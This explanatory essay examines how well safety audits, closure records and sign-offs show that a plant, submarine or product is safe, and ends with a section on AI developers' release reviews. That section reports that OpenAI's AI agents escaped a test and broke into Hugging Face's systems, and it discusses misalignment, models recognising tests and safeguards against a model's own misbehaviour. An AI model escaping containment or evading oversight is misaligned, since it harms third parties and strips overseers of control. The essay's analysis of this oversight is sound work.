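These links may be weak partly because reviewers ask for the wrong things. In the 2024 paper *Audit masquerade*, Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined what 327 corrective actions from safety audits were meant to change. Many of the actions dealt with administration, and Hutchinson explained on the podcast *The Safety of Work* that the audits were only weakly connected to physical improvements in safety.

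At the invented plant, an auditor who found the silent tank alarm might have asked for a new relay, or for a space for the supervisor's signature on the alarm-testing form. Either would be recorded as one finding and, later, one closure. If most of a site's findings are about forms, its closure rate mainly measures how well it maintains its forms. A better form can still prevent an accident, though, and the study classified the actions without counting the sites' later accidents. It can explain how a clean audit record might fail to predict safety, but not how often this happens. Hutchinson said on the podcast that audits "possibly" improve the safety of work, "but it depends."

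*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024), by the same three researchers, starts from accidents instead. They collected statements from 44 reports on major accidents about what an audit could have done but didn't, and sorted these into nine kinds of failure in four groups. In one group, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. In another, they did too little about known problems that were getting worse. In a third, people were confused about what the audit was for. The last group covers audits that concentrated on paperwork instead of critical hazards, or that "failed silently" because auditors praised a site's performance while missing the danger.

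Investigators would find some silent failures even if audits worked fairly well. Suppose that auditors praise 90% of safe sites and 30% of dangerous ones. Their praise would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety, yet three in ten accidents at dangerous sites would still follow a favourable audit. The 44 reports, like Rae and Alexander's four cases, are therefore better evidence of how reviews go wrong than of how often they do.

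Comparisons between countries are even weaker evidence. A 2015 New Zealand law required company directors to verify that their firms were managing safety, which many do through audits. Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, notes that the country's rate of deaths at work afterwards remained about twice Australia's and seven times Britain's. She argues that generic audits can miss a company's real risks. But the countries have different industries and count deaths differently, and her 2019 figure for New Zealand includes deaths from the Whakaari volcano eruption, which killed 22 people on tourist trips. Wassenaar calls for more research before anyone draws firm conclusions.

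### When more reports go with less danger

A low number of reported problems can be misleading too. Amy Edmondson expected better-run hospital teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. Her study, published in 1996, compared eight units in two hospitals. Other researchers counted errors over six months from patients' charts and staff reports, while Edmondson surveyed the staff about their teams and managers. The units with better leadership and closer working relationships had higher recorded error rates, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

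Edmondson suspected that the good teams recorded more errors because they were more willing to talk about them, not because they made more. She sent a second researcher, who did not know the error rates or survey results, to interview staff and watch them at work. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. In the least open units, nurses described being blamed or humiliated for mistakes.

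In her explanation, the number of recorded errors depends on both how many errors a unit makes and what share it records. A unit that makes 20 errors and records 90% of them has 18 on record, while a unit that makes 40 and records 20% has eight. A manager who rewarded the second unit for its cleaner record would be rewarding it for leaving errors unrecorded, and staff in the first unit would soon learn to do the same.

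However, Edmondson studied only eight units and had no measure of the true number of errors. Her study shows that recorded errors can rise with openness, but not that the units with more recorded errors harmed fewer patients.

In a 2000 study, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang measured each airline's danger by the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed, so a crash with a few deaths counted for less than one that killed everyone. They compared this risk with the rate of nonfatal incidents for large US airlines in the first half of the 1990s. The correlation was slightly negative, though it should have been positive if minor incidents were a warning of worse to come.

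The safer airlines may report more of their minor incidents, or minor incidents and fatal crashes may have different causes. The result may also be partly luck, since a handful of crashes accounted for all the deaths, and one more crash at a different airline could have changed the correlation. The study is a good reason not to rank airlines as safer for having either more or fewer minor incidents.

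With more data, the relationship seems to disappear. In 2015 Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues analysed nearly six million incident reports from British hospitals and found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate. Neither a low nor a high number of reports should therefore be taken as a sign of safety. The number depends on both how much danger there is and how willing people are to report it, so a reader can't interpret it without separate evidence about one of them.

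### Inspections that prevented injuries

The strongest evidence in favour of safety reviews comes from California, where the state's workplace-safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of firms in hazardous industries. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 firms inspected this way with 409 similar firms that had been eligible but not chosen. As in the Gujarat pollution experiment, chance decided which group each firm was in, so the inspected firms should not have been more dangerous or better managed than the others to begin with.

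Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected firms, relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that the inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which leave out unclaimed injuries. The true reduction in injuries would be larger than 9.4% if inspections made workers more likely to claim, and smaller if they made managers discourage claims.

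This is good evidence that inspections make workplaces safer, which Rae and Alexander would call ensurance. It is much weaker evidence about assurance, because the researchers compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, not firms that passed with firms that failed. An inspector who orders a firm to put guards on its saws prevents injuries even if the firm's insurer can learn nothing from the resulting certificate. Levine's result is therefore consistent with the disappointing results on checklists and accreditation.

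Even after an effective inspection, a regulator may not know whether every hazard was fixed. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2017) audited OSHA and estimated that OSHA had failed to ensure an adequate and timely fix for 12,808 of the violations it cited in the 2015 financial year, or 16%. Employers may have fixed some of these hazards, but OSHA couldn't be sure. Of the violations that were fixed, employers dealt with about a third during the inspection or within a day, when the inspector could often see the repair. The doubtful cases were among those that took longer.

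### New findings and old open items

Regulators' concern about large backlogs is consistent with the idea that many findings can be a good sign. The number of new findings depends on how many problems arise and how hard people look for them, while the age of open findings depends on how quickly people fix them.

Suppose 40 serious hazards arise at a plant each year. Staff fix the ones they report after a delay, and the ones they don't report last two years on average before someone happens to remove them. Over time, the average number of hazards present equals the number that arise per year multiplied by the average number of years each one lasts, a result known in queueing theory as Little's law. The table applies it to three invented plants.

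| | Open and quick | Silent and quick | Open and slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hazards reported | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Time to fix a reported hazard | 1 month | 1 month | 12 months |
| New findings per year | 36 | 10 | 36 |
| Open items at any time | 3 | About 1 | 36 |
| Unreported hazards at any time | 8 | 60 | 8 |
| All hazards at any time | 11 | 61 | 44 |

The silent plant has the cleanest record and the most hazards. A researcher who compared it with the open, quick plant would conclude that plants with more findings are safer. Comparing the open, quick plant with the open, slow one would suggest that plants with more unresolved items are more dangerous. Each conclusion would be right about the plants compared but wrong as a general rule.

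There is little direct statistical evidence on backlogs, and much of the case for watching them comes from accidents and near misses. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, engineers proposed in 1990 to cut openings in the structure around the lid of the reactor vessel so that workers could inspect and clean the lid properly. Managers repeatedly postponed the work. In 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to contain the pressure. The proposal would have been one among many in a count of open items, but its age and the importance of the equipment made it stand out.

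In September 2009, seven months before the Macondo blowout, a BP audit of the Deepwater Horizon offshore rig found 390 overdue maintenance jobs that would take 3,545 hours to complete. The main causes of the blowout were bad cement and a misread pressure test, which routine maintenance would not have fixed. The backlog may still have been a symptom of an overworked crew, but nobody has shown that rigs with more overdue maintenance explode more often.

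An open item's severity and age are more useful together than either is alone. An item can stay open for a year because the repair needs a planned shutdown, which is no cause for alarm if the plant can run safely until then. A severe item that has passed its due date three times is harder to excuse. Someone who can see only the total number of open items would learn more from a list of the oldest severe ones and the number of new findings in the same period.

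The age of open items also stops being informative once managers treat it as a target. Before the Challenger accident, Thiokol was asked to close items that had been open for six months or more. Closing them would lower the average age even if nobody fixed the hazards. Auditors can miss this if they check only the dates. For example, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Resolution of Safety Deficiencies* (2003) checked whether staff had carried out corrective actions on schedule, but stated that it had not determined whether the actions solved the problems.

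### Too few accidents to judge one site

Ten years without a major accident can be weak evidence that a plant is safe, even if every restart in that time was signed off. Suppose that a safe plant has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average and a dangerous one once in 100. The chance of ten years without a major accident is 99% at the safe plant and 90% at the dangerous one. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so ten accident-free years raise confidence that the plant is safe only from 0.80 to 0.81.

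Each year without an accident adds little evidence of safety. The plant would need about 198 such years to provide as much evidence as one clean record from the diligent review described earlier, which had a likelihood ratio of 6. Showing with 95% confidence that its accident rate is no higher than one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 accident-free years. A single major accident would be much stronger evidence, lowering confidence from 0.80 to 0.29.

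Pooling data from many sites helps, but detecting a difference in accident rates can still take decades. Suppose that plants with clean records average one major accident per 1,000 plant-years and other plants average two. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 45,000 plant-years of data, such as 1,000 plants over 45 years. During that time, the plants, their equipment and the rules for signing off would all change.

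Reviews also remove some of the evidence needed to test sign-offs. If reviewers refuse to let a plant start until someone repairs it, nobody finds out what would have happened without the repair. Accident counts therefore can't distinguish a refusal that prevented an accident from a needless one. Researchers can compare plants that started with a clean record to plants that started with open items, but the plants that reviewers thought too dangerous to start are missing from both groups.

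Events that happen more often are much easier to study. Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago used to have one serious safety event in every 2,977 operations. APPA's *New safety strategies reduced serious surgical events in children* reports that after the hospital changed its procedures, it went 39,654 operations without one. At the old rate, it would have expected about 13 events in that time, and the chance of having none was less than two in a million. The report describes a more than 13-fold improvement, but a smaller improvement and some luck could have produced the same result. With 95% confidence, the rate fell by a factor of more than four. This assumes that staff kept classifying events the same way, and that nobody chose the period afterwards because it had no events.

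Even in a hospital, some accidents are too rare to show whether a checklist works. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes operating rooms where software won't let staff continue the record of a case until they have ticked every item on the checklist. Compliance was essentially 100%, and no patient had the wrong operation. The newsletter praises the system but acknowledges that such mistakes are too rare to prove that it prevented any. If the software had no effect and one operation in 100,000 was the wrong one, a hospital that performs 20,000 a year would still have an 82% chance of going one year without a mistake and a 37% chance of going five.

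Companies that run plants and rigs often track safety by counting minor injuries, which are common enough to count every month. But precautions against slipping on a deck don't prevent blowouts, and the Deepwater Horizon's crew had just marked seven years without a lost-time accident when the well blew out. Small leaks of oil and gas would be a better guide, because a leak is the first step towards an explosion and an offshore platform may have enough of them to reveal a trend. The recorded number still depends on whether the crew reports them.

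## How to test whether a clean record was earned

Major accidents are too rare to show whether one plant's sign-offs deserve trust, but an auditor can test the record itself. An auditor can do some tests using only the tracking system, but others require going back to the plant to check whether the fixes work and what the reviewers missed. Staff can cheat on any of these tests, but another test will often reveal it.

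### Clues in the tracking system

Closing dates are the easiest evidence to check. The auditor looks for a cluster of closures just before a deadline, which may mean that staff closed items to meet the deadline rather than because the repairs were finished. Suppose one supervisor at the invented chemical plant, which restarted with 39 of its 40 findings closed, closed 26 of them on the last day. Reading a work order and a test result for each finding, at 20 minutes per finding, would have taken nearly nine hours.

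The supervisor may only have been catching up on paperwork for repairs that fitters had finished weeks earlier. The auditor can find out by comparing the closing dates with dates that other people recorded, such as the date the storeroom issued a new relay. A smooth pattern of closures proves little, because staff who want to avoid suspicion can spread their false closures over the month or keep moving the due dates.

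The auditor should also work out what share of items staff closed by repair, by paperwork and by accepting the risk. Someone who didn't close the items should read the files and note what physically changed. At the invented plant, 36 findings led to a change in equipment, procedures or training, but the record doesn't distinguish new hardware from new paragraphs in a manual. The auditor should count serious items separately, because otherwise a manager can raise the share of repairs by fixing dozens of loose handrails while accepting the few hazards that could destroy the plant.

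In some systems, the rules require staff to record work as complete when part of it is missing. When the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) refers a patient to an outside clinic, the clinic is supposed to send back medical records within 30 days of the appointment. If it doesn't, VHA policy requires staff to close the referral "administratively" and ask for the records three times within 90 days. The VA Office of Inspector General (2025) points out that this completes the referral without a medical record. A count of completed referrals can therefore include patients whose VHA doctors don't have the results.

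Repeat findings are evidence that earlier fixes left the cause in place. To measure them, the auditor groups findings by cause and type of equipment, then calculates what share of this year's findings match one that staff had already closed. Grouped this way, NASA's foam anomalies would have stood out as repeats. Staff can hide a repeat by describing it in new words or filing it under another category, so the auditor has to read the descriptions. Managers who punish repeats give inspectors a reason not to inspect the same place again.

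For the North American Regulators Working Group on Safety Culture's *Safety Culture Indicators Research Project* (2016), oil and gas regulators interviewed 50 of their own staff about what had worried or reassured them at companies. The resulting list of warning signs includes a falling number of reported incidents and hazards, treating each violation as a unique event that is unlikely to recur, and failing to check whether safety measures work. The list records regulators' impressions, and the group compared it with other safety-culture frameworks but not with companies' accident rates.

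The number of reopened items is harder to interpret. Each one means that somebody later judged a closure to be wrong, so a low number can mean that most closures were sound or that few were rechecked, and the number is always zero where nobody rechecks. The share of rechecked closures that staff had to reopen is more useful. If a site rechecked 60 closures and reopened six, about one in ten failed. The share can't be calculated for a site that rechecked none. Staff can keep it low by logging a returning problem as a new item, but the problem should then appear among the repeat findings.

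### Testing closures at random

An effectiveness check is better evidence than anything in the tracking system. Allford (2014) considers following up and closing audit actions the most problematic part of safety auditing in *The Process Safety Audit*. A longer version of the paper quotes Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which found after the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot that audits there had focused on whether a safety system was in place and had not checked whether people used it or whether it worked.

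To run the test, someone outside the team that closed the items picks a random sample and tries each fix on the real equipment, preferably months later and without warning. Allford reports a survey of large European companies in which most let their auditors choose what to examine, and only some chose purely at random. Only a random sample lets the auditor estimate how many closures in the rest of the record are unsound, though an experienced auditor who follows a hunch may well find more problems.

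Suppose an auditor tests 30 random closures at a site with 3,000 and finds all 30 sound. If a proportion *p* of the closures is unsound, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That is 21% if one closure in 20 is unsound, so a clean sample would not be very surprising. The chance falls to 5%, the usual cut-off for 95% confidence, when *p* is 9.5%. The auditor therefore can't rule out that nearly 10% of the closures, or about 285, are unsound. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

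| Closures tested | Highest unsound rate not ruled out if all are sound | Highest unsound rate not ruled out if one is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

A sample of 30 is much more informative at a small site. The invented plant has only 39 closures, so testing 30 leaves nine untested. If two of the 39 were unsound, the sample would have just under a 5% chance of missing both. An auditor who finds all 30 sound can therefore be 95% confident that at most one of the 39 is unsound.

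These figures hold only if the tester recognises every unsound closure. If the tester notices only four in five, a clean sample of 30 could still come from a record in which about 12% of closures are unsound. A silent tank alarm and a missing label also carry the same weight in these figures, so it makes sense to test every serious closure and sample the rest.

A site that learns early which items are in the sample can fix those and leave the others. One company in Allford's survey gives its sites only 24 hours' notice of an audit, which leaves little time for this. Staff may also tell the auditor that some of the chosen equipment isn't available that day. The auditor should record those items as unverified, because replacing them with easier ones would bias the sample.

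### Two reviewers and 30 problems

Checking closed findings can't reveal a hazard that nobody recorded. In a blind re-inspection, a second reviewer examines the same plant without seeing the first reviewer's list, ideally before anyone starts repairs. This measures the first review's detection power, or how likely it was to record a serious problem. In Gujarat, staff from engineering colleges did something similar by repeating auditors' pollution readings.

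The overlap between the two lists also gives an estimate of what both reviewers missed. Suppose that one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's 12, or a third. If the second reviewer finds a third of all problems, the 10 on their list are a third of the total, which must be 30:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

If one reviewer finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 4 of these are the same, they have found 18 between them (12 + 10 − 4). The estimated total is 30 (12 × 10 ÷ 4), so they have probably missed about 12. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones they catch the next time. Software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software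 inspections after 10 years research*. The estimate can help a manager decide whether to order another inspection, but El Emam and Laitenberger cautioned that researchers had done little to evaluate the method with only two inspectors.

With numbers this small, luck can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had found three problems in common, the estimate would be 40, with 21 missed. If they had found five in common, it would be 24, with seven missed.

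Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, because it covers only problems that the reviewers had some chance of finding. Suppose the plant also has 20 design faults that neither reviewer would notice, because both were trained to compare equipment with its drawing. Their lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30, although the true total would be 50.

The same thing happens less obviously when some problems are easier to find than others. Suppose a plant has 10 easy problems, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 13 problems, and they will share eight or nine, mostly easy ones. The estimate comes to about 20 when the true number is 50, even though the reviewers worked separately and honestly. A second reviewer with different training and different methods reduces this error but is unlikely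 to remove it. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on wiring and the other on pipes, because they will share few findings.

Reviewers who want a good result can get one by comparing notes. If the overlap in the first example rises from four to nine, the estimated total falls to 13, which is the number of problems they listed, so the review appears to have missed nothing.

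### Planting faults

An organisation can measure detection power more directly by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers find. Someone outside the review team might alter a copy of a drawing, put a false reading in a test record or disconnect an alarm on out-of-service equipment. That person keeps a sealed list and accounts for every planted fault before the plant restarts, since a forgotten one would be a new hazard.

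If reviewers find six of ten planted faults and 18 real ones, their detection power is about 60%, and the total number of real faults is again about 30 (18 divided by 0.6). With only ten planted faults, though, the true detection power could be from 26% to 88%. The method also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. A manager who wants a flattering score can plant obvious faults or drop hints, and reviewers who expect a test may search harder than usual.

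Even an honest organiser can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. At the invented plant, a drawing with a valve between a pressure vessel and its relief valve would have been an excellent test, but anyone who thought of planting it would probably have checked the real drawings for the same mistake.

### Whether reviews ever change a decision

An auditor can also go through several years of reviews and count how many delayed a start, changed a design or added a condition. This count shows whether findings affect what the organisation does. Suppose one system in ten has a serious problem at review, and reviewers find and act on 90% of these problems. Over 50 reviews they should act on four or five, and the chance that they act on none is less than 1%. If only one system in 100 has a serious problem, the chance that they act on none is 64%. Fifty approvals in a row are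 therefore suspicious only if there is other evidence, such as later failures, that some of the systems had serious problems.

Strict reviewers may record few changes, delays or refusals, because engineers who expect a difficult review will fix problems before it starts. The auditor should ask those engineers what they changed while preparing. A high count can also mislead, because reviewers can ask for trivial changes to look tough, and managers can schedule a spare week and call it a safety delay when they use it. One refusal that cost the organisation a lot of money is better evidence of strict review than a dozen small corrections.

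### When closing items becomes the target

Many managers set a target for the share of findings closed on time. Suppose staff at a plant fix and close 80 of every 100 findings by the due date, and head office demands 95. Hiring more fitters would help, but closing 15 more findings without fixing them is quicker. The closure rate then rises to 95% while the repair rate stays at 80%, so 15 of the 95 closures (16%) are unsound. Someone who saw only the closure rate would think the plant had become safer, but a random test of 30 closures would almost certainly find at least one that was unsound.

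Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, had a target of this kind, "Zero Late Tickets". A ticket is a request from someone who plans to dig, and the company usually has two working days to mark where its buried gas pipes and cables run. The CPUC, California's utilities regulator, found that PG&E undercounted many thousands of late tickets between 2012 and 2017, gave the regulator totals it knew were wrong, and employed too few trained staff to do the work on time. PG&E admitted that staff had deliberately falsified some tickets, and that its failures may have contributed to 67 cases of diggers hitting buried lines, one of which injured a city employee.

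According to the CPUC's investigators, records were already being falsified at PG&E when the company set its zero-late goal, and its own quality assurance group had been finding false records since 2009. The scale of the fraud is uncertain. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reports that investigators identified more than 135,000 potentially inaccurate records but could not determine which were deliberate and which came from a software fault. The CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision* set a total penalty of $110 million, including shareholder-funded improvements.

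Sometimes an organisation directly pays a contractor for closing safety issues. At Hanford in Washington State, the Department of Energy hired Bechtel to build a plant to treat radioactive waste left over from making nuclear weapons. Engineers had to find a way to keep the waste evenly mixed in its tanks, partly to avoid explosions. *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that from 2009 the department paid Bechtel about $24.2 million in incentive fees, based partly on resolving the mixing problem. The department later decided that the problem was not resolved and would take at least three more years of testing, but the contract gave it no way to recover the money.

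The fees also covered cost and schedule goals, and GAO doesn't claim that Bechtel knew the mixing problem remained. GAO proposes that the department could withhold such fees until someone independent has verified the solution. This remedy would work whether or not a contractor is honest.

An order to clear a backlog can have a similar effect. From 2012, the VHA told its medical centres to review thousands of referrals that had been open for more than 90 days and close them if warranted. GAO found that the VHA did not require staff to document why they closed each one. By May 2014 the backlog had shrunk considerably, but the VA Office of Inspector General found no reasonable assurance that staff had made sure patients received their care before closing the referrals. Many of the closures may have been correct, but without written reasons an auditor would have had to check the patients' files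 to find out.

### Submarines after Thresher

Sign-offs seem to have worked in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The programme began after USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan told a congressional committee that the exact cause is unknown. The Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that ice then blocked the air system that should have helped the submarine surface.

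The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the condition that the work did not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. If the other joints were similar, more than 400 were substandard, but the submarine still went to sea.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the accident. The programme certifies only that a submarine's hull and critical systems will keep water out, and that the crew can recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2011 book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that this narrow focus makes the extra rigour more practical.

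To certify work on a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact about quality that are based on observations, measurements or tests and that someone else can verify. Examples include weld records, pressure-test results and approved waivers. The worker signs to certify that the work met the requirements, an independent person reviews the evidence, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine. If the evidence is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however good it was. It does not accept estimates of the probability of an accident, because they usually cannot be verified. Under this rule, the prediction that a Boeing 787 battery cell would almost never vent would not have counted as evidence.

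Three separate offices share the decision. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but can choose only from designs the technical authority has approved. The technical authority also decides on waivers, and a safety and quality assurance office runs the audits. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the certification until the problem is resolved. The official must also hear and resolve dissenting opinions. A second review follows sea trials. Sullivan did not tell the committee how often anyone had stopped a certification, which would have been good evidence of whether people use this power.

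SUBSAFE has two main types of audit. In a certification audit, auditors check a planned sample of the work on one submarine, including some installed equipment. In a functional audit, they examine an organisation, such as a shipyard or the Navy's own headquarters, by reading procedures and watching work in progress. According to Leveson, a typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE sites. They know the work and take lessons home, but they may be lenient with colleagues who could one day audit them. The auditors start by assuming that the site complies with the requirements and try to confirm it. This is almost the opposite of Haddon-Cave's advice after the Nimrod accident, which was to look for danger.

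The Navy found weaknesses in its own system in the mid-1980s. Until then it had audited only individual submarines, and staff had come to assume that a follow-up audit would find nothing. A senior review found that past success had made people complacent and that they were treating standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy responded by auditing every level of the organisation. No certified submarine had sunk during the lax years, so counting losses would not have revealed the problem.

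In 2017, a laboratory employee at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, noticed altered test cards. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the foundry's director of metallurgy had falsified strength and toughness results for 32 years. These covered more than 240 batches, about half of the steel castings the foundry made for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the foundry's owner reported the discrepancies but then misled the Navy about whether they were fraudulent.

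Shipbuilders used these castings in submarine hulls, so the false results were presumably part of the evidence for certification. Requiring verifiable evidence gives little protection if nobody checks it. If half the castings were substandard, a second laboratory that retested five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one substandard casting.

### Other explanations for the submarine record

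The Navy usually says that it lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years before SUBSAFE and has never lost a certified one since. Sullivan counts 16 losses from 1915 to 1963, while Leveson lists 15. The drop in losses looks less sudden when Leveson's list is divided at the end of 1944.

| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1944 | 12 | One every 2.5 years |
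| 1945 to April 1963 | 3 | One every 6 years |
| June 1963 to 2010 | 1, not certified | One in 47 years |

Submarine losses had already become less frequent before SUBSAFE existed, perhaps because of better designs and the end of the war. Three submarines were lost in the first 18 of the 65 years after 1945, and the only later loss was of a submarine without SUBSAFE certification. Not counting that later loss, the chance that all three would fall in the first 18 years if the danger had stayed constant is about 2%. But the Navy started SUBSAFE because Thresher sank, so that loss had to come before it. Leaving out Thresher raises the chance to 8%, and also counting the later loss raises it to 19%. These rough figures ignore changes in fleet size and in how submarines operated.

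The later loss was USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had deferred Scorpion's SUBSAFE inspections to shorten an overhaul, and had not made the design changes that followed Thresher. The most likely cause of the sinking was one of Scorpion's own torpedoes exploding, and SUBSAFE doesn't cover weapons, so the loss is weaker evidence for the programme than it first appears. It is fair not to blame SUBSAFE for Scorpion, and by the same reasoning other safety programmes and well-trained crews deserve some of the credit for the certified submarines that survived.

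After Thresher, the Navy also changed the submarines themselves. It improved the system for surfacing in an emergency and let crews shut off seawater pipes from a central panel. Those changes would have saved lives even if the certificates had been worthless as evidence. Generous design margins may have helped too, since the Navy has kept the submarines with suspect steel in service under extra monitoring.

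The best evidence for SUBSAFE is an accident that tested a submarine's hull and recovery systems in the kind of emergency for which the Navy had certified them. On 8 January 2005 USS San Francisco, then 26 years old, hit an underwater mountain head-on. One crew member died and the bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the emergency surfacing system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. This was only one submarine, and its design deserves part of the credit.

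## Who reviews and signs inside AI developers

In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, any of three offices can stop a submarine's certification. At OpenAI, the chief executive can release an AI model even if the company's safety reviewers object. OpenAI sets this out in its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company uses or releases it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published frameworks, but some leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

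### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and one at "Critical" could create a new kind of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the whole process without human help.

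Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores they chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. They send the results in a capabilities report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group considers the results but is not bound by them. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer study, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

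If a model has reached a threshold, staff also write a safeguards report, which is close to a safety case. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, the remaining risk and any notable weaknesses in the information. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or advise that the safeguards are too weak and suggest better ones. OpenAI tells the group to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

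The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own requirements, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. A model could therefore fail the review and later pass it with the same safeguards.

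The chief executive, or someone they designate, then accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The group can't block a release by withholding its advice, because leadership can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI can release a model without the committee's approval, so a reversal could come after the model is public.

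It is less clear who prepares the evidence. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had moved its preparedness team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders in all three areas report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, the people who prepare the evidence work for the company that wants to release the model.

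### Using a model inside the company

An AI model can do damage before its release if employees give it access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI's 2025 framework therefore covers some models used only by its own staff. Under the framework, a model with High cyber ability needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and a model at any Critical threshold needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, praises the framework for addressing internal use but argues that it is a weak commitment because it never states how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

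OpenAI has since described a stricter process, after its AI agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It says the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" be involved in these decisions. Internal use now needs a sign-off, but OpenAI hasn't promised that either body will review every decision.

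OpenAI wants to start reviewing even earlier. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", partly because new and unexpected behaviour can appear each time models become more capable.

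### A threshold without a published standard

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't contain such a standard, because OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that threshold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might be at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and said that both met the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's assurance that it had applied "our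 strongest safeguards yet".

"Strongest yet" compares the safeguards with earlier ones. A reader who has only the 2025 framework can't check whether they are strong enough for a Critical model, though OpenAI may well have settled on a Critical standard internally.

### Anthropic's risk reports

OpenAI's framework is built around individual releases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also writes risk reports that cover several models at once. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets rules for what these reports contain, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) mainly covers Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2".

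Much of the August report is an argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic makes eight claims and says roughly how confident it is in many of them. It thinks a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. If one did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. A reader can challenge each of these claims, which a signature alone doesn't allow.

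In one section, Claude reviews the assessment. A model can catch gaps in an argument, but Claude is an odd choice of independent reviewer because its developer wrote the assessment, which is about Claude models.

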